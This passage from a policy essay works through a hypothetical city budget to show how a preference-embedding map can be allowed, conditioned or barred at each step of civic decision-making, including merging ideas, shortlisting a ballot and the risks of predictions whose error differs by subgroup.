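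Strict rules could also backfire. A small county that couldn't afford to comply might return to poorly attended town hall meetings, which represent the public worse than a flawed map does. The requirements should therefore grow with the map's influence. A county that uses the map only to describe opinions would need to publish its data and settings and link its claims to the original statements. If it used the map to remove options, it would also need to rerun the analysis and report error rates. If the result was going to bind anyone, it would need to hold a vote.

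### A city divides a budget

Imagine a city with $3 million for neighbourhood projects. Over six weeks, 3,000 residents submit 900 ideas and vote on some of each other's. Staff build a preference embedding from the comments and votes. Under the eight norms, they could use it as follows:

| Step | Status | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Map the main groups and areas of agreement | Allowed | The city publishes the settings and links each claim to statements and votes |
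| Merge similar ideas | Conditional | Authors can see the merger and undo it |
| Cut 900 ideas to a ballot of 20 | Conditional | The city reruns the analysis, gives reasons for omissions and provides another way onto the ballot |
| Predict support among people who didn't vote on an idea | Conditional | The city reports error rates by group and never adds predictions to votes |
| Advise the council | Conditional | A named official gives reasons for following or rejecting the advice |
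| Divide the money by distances on the map | Barred | The map would be the sole basis of the decision |
| Fill in ballots for residents who don't vote | Barred | A prediction isn't a vote, and these residents haven't authorised a model |

When merging similar ideas, an embedding could place "Open the park at night" beside "Don't open the park at night" and treat them as one proposal. Notifying both authors of the merge would take little effort and would probably catch the mistake.

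Cutting the list deserves the most care, since the other 880 ideas will never reach a vote. Suppose the city announces five settings in advance and ranks the ideas under each. Fourteen ideas make the top 20 every time, and they go on the ballot. Another 15 make it under only some settings, so the analysis can't settle which of them belong there. A panel of randomly selected residents hears from their supporters and picks six in public. Any other idea that collects 100 signatures also joins the ballot, so people can still get a vote on an idea that the map ranked too low.

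Checking predictions only for the city as a whole could miss a serious error in one part of it. Suppose a model predicts whether people prefer a park or longer library hours. It is right about 85% of the 2,400 participants who live west of the river and 60% of the 600 who live east of it, and its accuracy on each side is the same for people who prefer the park and people who prefer the library. Two thirds of the participants in the west prefer the park, and two thirds of those in the east prefer the library. The model predicts 41% support for the library across the city, very close to the true figure of 40%, but it predicts 53% in the east, where the true figure is 67%. If the city divided $600,000 for the east in proportion to predicted support, the library there would get $320,000 instead of $400,000.

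Residents then vote on the ballot, and the council counts only votes that people cast. The council can say beforehand that it expects to follow the result, but it adopts the budget by its own recorded vote and explains any departure from the result. If the residents' vote counts as a local referendum, an EU city would also have to check the AI Act before using software that tells people which projects match their views.

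If only 800 of the 3,000 participants have cast a ballot in the final vote three days before the deadline, someone may suggest using the map to fill in the other 2,200 ballots. The norms rule this out, but the city could use the map to see which groups have voted least and send them a reminder.
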